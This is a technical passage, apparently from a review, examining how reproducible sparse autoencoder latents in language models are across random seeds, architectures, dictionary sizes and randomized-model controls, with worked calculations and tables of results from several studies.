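The threshold is an even weaker test of geometry, which depends on the angles between latents. Two latents 60 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.5. If each has a partner within 46 degrees in another dictionary, the two partners could coincide or point in almost opposite directions. If each latent's decoder cosine with its partner is at least 0.96, each partner lies within about 16 degrees, and the cosine between the partners must fall between about −0.04 and 0.89. So even a high match rate for single latents doesn't show that a cluster has the same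 shape in both runs. To check the shape, an experimenter has to recompute the cosines among the partners.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained from different seeds shared only about 30 percent of their latents when each had 131,000 latents and was trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 percent. Matched pairs of latents fell into two groups by cosine similarity, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs, so the result is not very sensitive to the exact threshold for counting a latent as shared.

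When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 percent chance of a match in each run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would have no match in all eight. Some latents are therefore much easier to reproduce than others.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents reappear across seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, on one billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one anchor SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

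A latent is *stable* if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5 percent. By these definitions, about half the latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable, though the figures vary slightly across the paper. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

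| Study | SAEs compared | Difference between runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Initial weights | Shared by encoder and decoder, both above 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Initial weights | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Initial weights | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
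| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Training seed | Average one-to-one cosine | About 0.80 |

These results are less contradictory than they look. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, and their SAEs are larger and reconstruct feedforward outputs, whereas the other two studies use the residual stream. An average cosine of 0.80 can also hide many failed matches. If 70 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80. The type of SAE and the value of *k* also affect agreement.

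Latents that fire rarely tend to match worst across seeds. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than latents with counterparts in all nine SAEs.

Stability can also be partly predicted from a single run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics of one dictionary to separate stable from unstable latents, with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the six, the crowding of a latent's neighbourhood, scored between 0.81 and 0.86 by itself, so a latent's chance of reappearing depends partly on the geometry around it.

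### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of stable and unstable latents by setting groups of them to zero. They zeroed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire on fewer tokens (0.18 percent on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Zeroing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The factor of four more than makes up for the difference in frequency, but it does not correct for differences in strength, and more of the stable latents fire strongly. Part of the gap in damage may therefore be due to the larger contributions of stable latents.

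Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic explanations for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy using only the explanations.

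In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the directions that reappeared most often. After brief training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. During that training, however, some latents moved to directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions also help with reconstruction.

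Unstable latents can also have clear meanings. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The explanation of this latent predicted its firing with a score of 0.865, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

### A subspace that recurs

A latent that fails to reappear may have found something that the other run missed. Alternatively, both runs may have covered the same part of the space with different directions. To tell these cases apart, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that stable and unstable latents occupy. They measured the effective rank of equally large sets of decoder directions:

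| Share of other runs in which the latents reappear | Effective rank, as a share of 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but they are low-dimensional only by comparison, since 451 is more than half of the 768 dimensions. The numbers also understate how close the stable directions are to full rank. Any random set of directions has uneven singular values by chance, so even 768 isotropic directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.80.

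Most unstable latents are probably not leftovers from initialization, which would have been a simple explanation of their instability. Latents that had barely moved from an isotropic start would be spread at least as widely as the stable ones, but the unstable latents have lower rank.

Two tests compared the subspaces across seeds. In the first, a linear classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost equally well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score less than 0.2. In the second, the main axes of one run's unstable directions captured nearly as much of another run's unstable directions as the other run's own main axes did.

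The second test needs a stricter baseline. Two unrelated 451-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.59. All the runs also receive the same anisotropic activations, so even random directions matched to the activations' covariance would tend to align with the same axes in every run. The classifier is better evidence because it can tell the two groups apart even though stable latents also come from those activations.

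How an experimenter selects the latents can also raise the overlap. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared subspaces in a model of protein structure, using latents for the 20 amino acids as known positive cases. The subspaces' overlap across seeds was 0.85 with partners chosen by decoder cosine and 0.36 with partners chosen by firing pattern. Choosing partners by decoder cosine partly guarantees that their decoder subspaces will overlap.

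### The rank-2 model

Gerasimov and colleagues explain the result as a choice of basis. Any vector in a plane can be written as a combination of two directions, and many different pairs of directions work. If the reconstruction loss is nearly the same for these pairs, the initial weights can determine which pair an SAE learns. SAEs trained from different seeds would then reproduce the same plane but not the same directions within it.

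One test used 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, with a reappearance rate near 1. For the 20 features in the plane, the rate was only about 0.25, and the latents matched the planted directions poorly. Even so, the subspace spanned by the corresponding latents was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

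A choice of basis within the plane cannot fully explain this result, at least with the usual threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, a latent matches any direction in the plane within 46 degrees on either side, a range that covers a quarter of the circle. If another SAE had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, at least one would fall in that quarter 99.7 percent of the time, so the reappearance rate should be close to 1. So either many of the latents lie partly outside the plane, probably because they mix in other features, or the SAEs place very few latents in it.

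The explanation works better for GPT-2. Two unrelated sets of 1,500 directions in a 450-dimensional subspace would have best matches of only about 0.16, so dictionaries from different seeds could span exactly the same subspace and still have no matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues present basis choice as one demonstrated mechanism and do not claim it explains every unstable latent.

An SAE can fail to settle on particular directions even when the activations contain them. In the synthetic data, there were exactly 20 true directions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered many of them by taking inputs on which a single unstable latent fired and adding that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, which leaves roughly the planted feature that the latent was standing in for. The resulting vectors clustered around the true directions, and the cluster centres matched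 the planted features much better than the SAE's latents did. The method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, so it can't yet be used on real models.

### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

A poor match may also mean that training was too short. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares every agreement score with that of random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoders stayed within 1.5 percent of that of random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when the latents fired and what they did lagged behind.

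In a related ICML abstract, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer for modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the average best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. That is 2.44 times the random value, so the random value must be about 0.30. With this baseline, a score within 1.5 percent of the random value would allow fewer than one perfect match per hundred latents.

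Ratios of agreement to the random value are not comparable across models. For Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. The random value is at most about 0.13 for dictionaries of the sizes tested, so the average cosine was at most about 0.61. The ratio is nearly twice the small transformer's, but the average cosine is lower.

These results fit Korznikov and colleagues' observation that an SAE reached most of its final explained variance while its directions were still close to their random initialization. They also suggest that experimenters should check whether a low match rate is still rising before attributing it to the model or the sparsity rule.

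The amount of training data also affects how many latents match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched by Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2 percent with 5 million tokens, 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 and 50 million tokens.

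Some of this agreement may come from shared initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the initial weights were independent. Shared initial weights could also help explain why, with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67 percent of latents although only 2 percent passed the threshold, since both matrices may have kept traces of the same initial directions. The later rise is harder to explain this way because the reference SAE stayed the same.

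Shared initial weights also affect published collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They therefore suspect that an earlier study's success in matching latents across adjacent layers of Gemma depended on the shared seed.

### Variance and shared bias

In statistics, an estimate can be wrong because it varies from sample to sample or because it misses in the same direction every time. These errors are called variance and bias. Apart from scaling, the decoder direction that run *s* learns for a feature *f* can be written in the same way:

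v⁽ˢ⁾ = f + b + n⁽ˢ⁾,

where n⁽ˢ⁾ changes with the seed and *b* is an error that every run shares. Comparing seeds measures n⁽ˢ⁾. It can't detect *b*, because *b* is the same on both sides of the comparison.

Absorption can make SAEs trained from different seeds agree on the wrong direction. If two SAEs learn the absorbed direction (*p* + *c*)/√2 for a child feature *c* with parent *p*, their directions will match with a cosine of 1, although each has a cosine of only 0.71 with *c*. The overlap between the parent's and child's latents will also be the same in both runs, so adding more seeds would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong direction.

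Some of these errors come from the training objective. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* analyses sparse reconstruction over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a finite sample. Merged and split features can appear even in that setting, so more data or more seeds would not necessarily remove them. The paper also derives alternative solutions that depend on the seed, because a latent that forms early changes the error left for later ones. An objective can therefore produce both bias shared across seeds and variance between them.

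Agreement between seeds can rise while correctness falls. Paulo and Belrose found that a larger *k* lowered agreement, whereas absorption generally decreases as L0 rises. They conclude that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. Choosing *k* for the highest agreement might therefore produce an SAE with more absorption.

Training procedures can also create agreement directly. In Liu's experiments, resampling dead latents raised the average best cosine between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, above the 0.73 that ordinary training eventually reached. This is probably because resampling copies poorly reconstructed inputs into the decoder, and early in training both runs reconstruct the same inputs badly. The agreement then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Li cites a similar finding by Brzozowski and Chung, who attribute the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to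 how they start training and to the choice of stability score.

Statistics of a whole dictionary are especially likely to match across seeds. The random dictionaries in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* all came very close to the cross-talk floor, although they had learned nothing. So if a spectrum or an average nearest-neighbour distance is the same for every seed, it may reflect only the number of latents, the dimension and the training rules.

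If a latent in one SAE has no match in another, that is equally weak evidence that SAE training created its direction. Suppose a model has 800 features and each SAE has 80 latents. If two SAEs each perfectly recovered a random 80 features, they would share only about eight, even though every latent in both would be inherited from the model.

Training an SAE with more latents than the data has features can also lower the agreement between seeds, even when each run finds every feature, because the spare latents can settle on different approximations of the same features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features. The best 80 latents matched the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between seeds, over all 160 latents, was only 0.77. If the latents that tracked features agreed across seeds at about 0.95, the spare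 latents must have averaged about 0.59.

Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two TopK SAEs must agree. Each SAE must reconstruct the data perfectly with *k* latents, and its encoder must recover any *k*-sparse combination of its decoder directions. The data must also include enough different combinations of features. The two dictionaries are then identical apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct the data perfectly, and nobody can check the last condition without knowing the features, so the theorem doesn't show that a high score on a language model means the directions are right.

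A cosine well above 0.7 between latents from independent isotropic starts rules out the random initialization as the source of their position, so the position must come from something the runs share. This could be the model or the text, but it could also be a training setting such as the sparsity rule, the dictionary size or the objective. An experimenter has to change each of these settings separately to find out.

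## Comparing architectures and dictionary sizes

Changing the architecture varies one of the settings that runs with different seeds share, usually the sparsity rule. The shared error *b* in a learned direction then splits into two parts:

b = b_type + b_common.

Some of the geometry that training creates depends on the sparsity rule, and some comes from what the architectures have in common. If a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE learn the same direction from independent starts, neither rule alone is likely to have produced it. But both types rebuild an activation by adding up fixed directions, keep latent activations at zero or above, and minimise squared error, and they are usually trained on the same text. Absorption occurs with both L1 and TopK, so SAEs of both types can learn the same absorbed direction, just as SAEs trained from two different seeds can.

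To interpret a mismatch between architectures, we also need to know how well SAEs of the same architecture match each other. If only 75 percent of a TopK SAE's latents reappear in another TopK SAE, a 70 percent match with a ReLU SAE would be weak evidence that the sparsity rule matters.

### How stable each type is

Gerasimov and colleagues trained five types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each type, they counted stable latents, which reappear in nearly all the other runs of that type, and unstable ones, which reappear in almost none.

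| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
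| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

In these figures, the sparsity rule strongly affects how much the seed matters. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are almost equally sensitive to it, while ReLU SAEs have hardly any unstable latents. The order of the types stayed the same when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cosine threshold for a match. All of the figures compare an SAE with others of its own type, so they don't show whether a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE learn the same directions.

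Among TopK SAEs, a larger *k* improves reconstruction and lowers stability. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a smaller *k* leaves fewer nearly equivalent solutions for training to reach. They also trained TopK SAEs with a loss that gives more weight to errors along axes where the activations vary little. This reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

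A shared bias also makes runs agree, so the most stable architecture is not necessarily the most faithful to the model. Principal component analysis, an extreme example, returns the same axes every time, but they are mutually perpendicular and there are at most *d* of them, so they cannot match a larger number of overlapping features.

The L1 penalty has this kind of bias towards absorbed directions, and the ReLU SAE had the most absorption in the OrtSAE comparison on Gemma. ReLU SAEs in the table above also explain the least variance at a comparable L0. Some of the variance they miss may come from rare features, which other SAE types represent with latents that differ between seeds. Leaving out these features would by itself make an SAE look more stable.

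### Planted features with equal and unequal frequencies

In a real model, nobody can check whether a stable direction is correct, so Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data with known feature directions alongside the frozen baselines. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on it, giving each the correct dictionary size and L0.

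When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because the two are so similar on GPT-2, and it may not carry over to real activations.

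The three failing types still explained about 67 percent of the variance. That is weak reconstruction in this setting, because 3,200 random directions with 20 active would explain about 60 percent, by the same rough calculation as for the frozen decoders. Korznikov and colleagues describe the 67 percent as reasonably strong.

The true directions would do only a little better with a simple encoder that takes dot products. Interference from the 20 active features gives an inactive feature's score a standard deviation of about 0.45, while an active feature's score averages 1. With 3,180 inactive features, only about a third of the 20 highest scores would belong to active ones, and the reconstruction would explain roughly 70 percent of the variance. Finding the right directions during training would therefore improve reconstruction only slightly, and explained variance barely distinguishes a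 correct dictionary from a random one.

In a second version of the data, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. This is closer to real text, where a few features are common and most are rare. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four had an explained variance of 0.71. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

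The feature frequencies explain much of this preference. In this distribution, the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all activations, and the most frequent 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. A rare feature contributes so little to the average error that learning it barely lowers the loss.

Two architectures can therefore agree because they favour the same features. If a BatchTopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE each recover only the most frequent 8 percent of features, their dictionaries will share about 250 correct directions, but comparing them won't reveal the other 2,900 or so features that both missed. A map of neighbours drawn from the shared directions would show how the frequent features are arranged and could look quite different from a map of all the features.

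### Planted features that occur together

Features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are independent, whereas features of real text often occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger synthetic dataset that includes such relationships. It has 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active per input. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The data also include weaker random correlations between features.

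Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, reasoning that a real model has more features than any SAE has latents. They used seven values of L0, with five seeds for each. They measured recovery by applying Song and colleagues' average one-to-one cosine to latents and planted features. They also calculated an F1 score for how well each latent detects its best-matching feature.

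| SAE type | Recovery and detection | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 | Poor |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | In between, and close to each other | In between |
| Matching Pursuit | Poor | Best |

A Matching Pursuit SAE, the design from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, selects latents one at a time. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases chance overlaps between features, this SAE exploited the overlaps, explaining more variance but recovering the features less well. The other SAE types explained less variance as the overlaps grew.

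Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974. A linear readout could therefore recover the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. This setup is a best case for SAEs because every planted feature is a single direction.

When features were more strongly correlated, most SAEs explained more variance but had slightly lower F1 scores, as expected if SAEs mix correlated features. The effect on how well directions matched was less clear. Matryoshka SAEs did not explain more variance, apparently because more of their latents died.

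Which type of SAE does best depends on the data. Matryoshka SAEs did best on data with planted trees, which suit their objective, but were no better than BatchTopK on Korznikov and colleagues' flat data. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure when the trees were deeper, yet matched the planted directions best when each feature's strength varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. These shifts in ranking are a reason not to treat any one architecture as the reference that others should reproduce.

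The benchmark could also directly test for induced geometry. Its planted directions are random and adjusted to reduce their overlaps, so a parent is no closer to its children than to any other feature. If a tree's latents were close together in a trained dictionary, that closeness would have to come from training the SAE on features that occur together. The benchmark's metrics compare latents with features, so this test would also need to measure the cosines between latents.

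*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds controls to the same data, including SAEs with random weights, an SAE with a shuffled decoder, and an oracle with the correct directions and activations. The shuffled decoder, like Li's shuffled encoder rows, leaves the set of directions unchanged, so the recovery score stays the same even though the SAE no longer works.

### Larger dictionaries

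SAEs that differ only in their random seed also have the same number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries approach a single correct list of features. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them by *stitching*, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one.

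For each latent in the larger SAE, the method first finds the closest decoder direction in the smaller SAE. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, the latent counts as *novel*, and adding it to the smaller SAE usually improves reconstruction. Otherwise, it counts as a *reconstruction latent*. Adding a reconstruction latent usually makes reconstruction worse because the SAE then represents the same information twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

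In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, a little over half the difference in error between the two SAEs. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information that the larger one had.

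Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three shapes that each come in three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every input. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and training for sparsity favours this because only one is active at a time. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require one feature to depend on another, since any colour can go with any shape.

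The change arranges the decoder directions in a regular three-by-three grid. If the six features are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four combinations that share its colour or shape, and 0 with the other four. The model has only six perpendicular directions, but a researcher who saw the grid might conclude that the model itself arranges coloured shapes this way.

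Such combinations also make it harder to tell novel latents from reconstruction latents. A direction made of two equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.71 with each part, just above the threshold. With three such parts the cosine is 0.58, so the latent would count as novel even though the smaller SAE already has all three. The threshold predicts the effect on error fairly well on average, but Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two published Gemma SAEs.

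To find combinations directly, they trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four active per direction, and explained 55 percent of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts were also similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

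The calculation for random directions implies that a dictionary that had learned nothing would explain only about 5 percent, so the large SAE's directions share parts. Either SAE training or GPT-2 itself could have combined those parts. GPT-2 may represent Einstein with a direction that overlaps its directions for scientists and Germany, and a meta-SAE would break that direction down in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka directions share less structure. This is better evidence that the training procedure matters, because only the objective changed.

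SAEs of the same size agreed closely, with 94 percent of latents above the 0.7 threshold. These SAEs used a sparsity penalty, so the result fits the high stability of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. A researcher who compared only different seeds at one size would find nearly complete agreement and miss that the set of directions changes at the next size up. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one correct set of units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

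### Changing the reconstruction loss

All the SAEs compared so far learn to reproduce activations with a small squared error. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) changes this objective. Its *end-to-end* SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the model and learns to keep the next-token predictions the same. Training doesn't directly reward it for matching the activations. A third version also has to match the activations at later layers, which stops it from reaching the right predictions through unusual activations in those layers.

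The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 that disturb the predictions by a similar amount. Each started with 46,080 latents.

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69 | 26,000 | Highest | High |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.166 lower | Low |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.04 lower | High |

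The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents (a higher L0), and its decoder directions were closer together. Braun and colleagues interpret this closeness as a sign of more feature splitting, some of it for distinctions that hardly affect the predictions. The other differences in the table don't easily explain the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a lower L0 usually increases overlap, and within each type of SAE here, those with fewer live latents had closer neighbours.

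The plain end-to-end SAE's low overlap and low agreement between seeds could also occur if many latents had stayed near their random starting directions. The third version's result is more convincing because its directions do recur across seeds, but the effect is much smaller, a difference of 0.04.

Braun and colleagues also matched directions between SAE types. Most directions in the plain end-to-end SAE had no close counterpart in the ordinary SAE. Directions in the version that matches later layers fell into two groups, one with close counterparts in the ordinary SAE and one without. Directions in the first group persist when the SAE has to reproduce something different, which is stronger evidence that they come from the model than persisting after a change from TopK to BatchTopK.

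A direction that appears only in the ordinary SAE may still be inherited from the model. Activations can vary in ways that do not affect later layers, and an SAE trained to reproduce activations has to represent that variation. The comparison with end-to-end SAEs is therefore better for identifying directions that affect the model's output than for identifying those created by SAE training.

### Curved manifolds

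When two architectures learn different directions, it is natural to assume that at least one of them is wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains how both can be right. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for concepts such as weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours lie along *manifolds*, smooth curved shapes with few dimensions. Moving an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changes the model's output smoothly. An SAE has only straight directions, and it can cover a curved shape in three ways:

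- In **capture**, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold. The same latents fire for every point, and their strengths indicate the position.
- In **shattering**, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches rarely fire together.
- In **dilution**, many latents with overlapping stretches fire at once, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

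The paper proves that an ideal sparse encoder that reconstructs the manifold well must capture it if *k* decoder directions span the manifold's subspace and no two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3. In the OrtSAE comparison, the average BatchTopK latent had a neighbour at a cosine of about that size, so the theorem doesn't apply to such dictionaries, even for a circle.

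In synthetic tests, how well TopK SAEs captured manifolds depended on L0, the number of active latents per input. The data mixed 48 planted manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, and the SAEs had 512 latents. Capture was best at an L0 of about four. The manifolds shattered at lower values and became diluted at higher ones.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama: ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. On average, reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, a sign of dilution. For years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that track the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that track the decade. For weekdays, the shape of the regions where latents fired varied with the architecture. TopK latents divided the space by angle and ReLU latents by flat boundaries,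 as Hindupur and colleagues' account predicts.

A simple example shows how different dictionaries can be equally good. Suppose the activations for a concept are spread evenly over a sphere in four dimensions. Eight latents, one for each direction along four perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. So can eight latents along another four perpendicular axes:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

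Both sets use the same number of latents on average, with the same activation strengths, so they are equally good on reconstruction error and sparsity. But every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so a search for matches above 0.7 would find none. The four-dimensional subspace is inherited from the model, while the choice of axes within it depends on the seed or the sparsity rule. If the activations cluster at certain points, as they would for the seven days of the week, some axes will reconstruct them better than others, and the two sets will no longer be exactly equivalent.

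People could use this argument to explain away any disagreement, so it needs to be tested in each case. If two groups of latents cover the same manifold, they should span nearly the same subspace, and their subspaces should overlap more than those of random directions drawn with the activations' covariance. The two groups should also reconstruct the manifold's points about equally well.

Finding the groups is also difficult. Under capture, the latents for one manifold can be nearly perpendicular, and under shattering, latents for distant stretches can point in quite different directions. A search for clusters of high cosines may therefore miss the manifold. The researchers compared five ways of grouping latents, using the top three latents for each of three manifolds: colours, weekdays and temperatures. Decoder cosines failed to separate the three groups. The two methods that worked best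 both use firing patterns. One takes the chance that a latent fires when another does, and the other fits an *Ising model*, a formula from physics that gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and sᵢ is 1 if latent *i* fires and −1 if it doesn't. The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires overall. A positive Jᵢⱼ then means that two latents tend to fire together, as in capture, and a negative one that they avoid each other, as in shattering. Nine latents make a small test, but the method also found a manifold that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

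ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs share the assumption that each unit is a single direction. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, has developed *block-sparse featurizers*, in which each unit is instead a subspace spanned by a block of directions that tend to fire together. Comparing one with an ordinary SAE would vary the single-direction assumption.

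## Training the same autoencoder on a randomly initialized model

Varying the SAE's seed, size or sparsity rule leaves the model unchanged. To test what the model's learned weights contribute, an experimenter replaces them with random numbers and trains the SAE on the new activations, keeping the architecture, text and SAE recipe the same. If a pattern disappears, it depended on something the model had learned, although SAE training may also have helped shape it.

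### What a random copy keeps

Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with three kinds of random copy, and with trained models given noise as input. The *embeddings* in the table are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Version | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomized, with new embeddings | The text, one fixed vector per token, the mean and variance of each weight matrix | Everything else the model learned |
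| Re-randomized, with trained embeddings | The same, plus the learned token vectors | What the layers learned |
| Step 0, the model before training | The text, one fixed vector per token, the original scale of the weights | Everything learned, including changes in scale |
| Noise inputs | All the trained layers | Token identity, since each occurrence of a word gets a new random vector |

All three random copies still preserve much of the text's structure. Every occurrence of "papers" starts from the same vector, and common words produce more activations than rare ones. Attention layers with random weights also mix in vectors from earlier tokens, so words that occur together affect each other's activations.

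Re-randomizing each matrix preserves the mean and variance of its entries. These determine the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, but not how evenly that sum is spread among them. A trained matrix may have a few singular values much larger than the rest, while those of a random matrix with the same total are usually far more even. A random copy can therefore have activations that are much less anisotropic than the trained model's.

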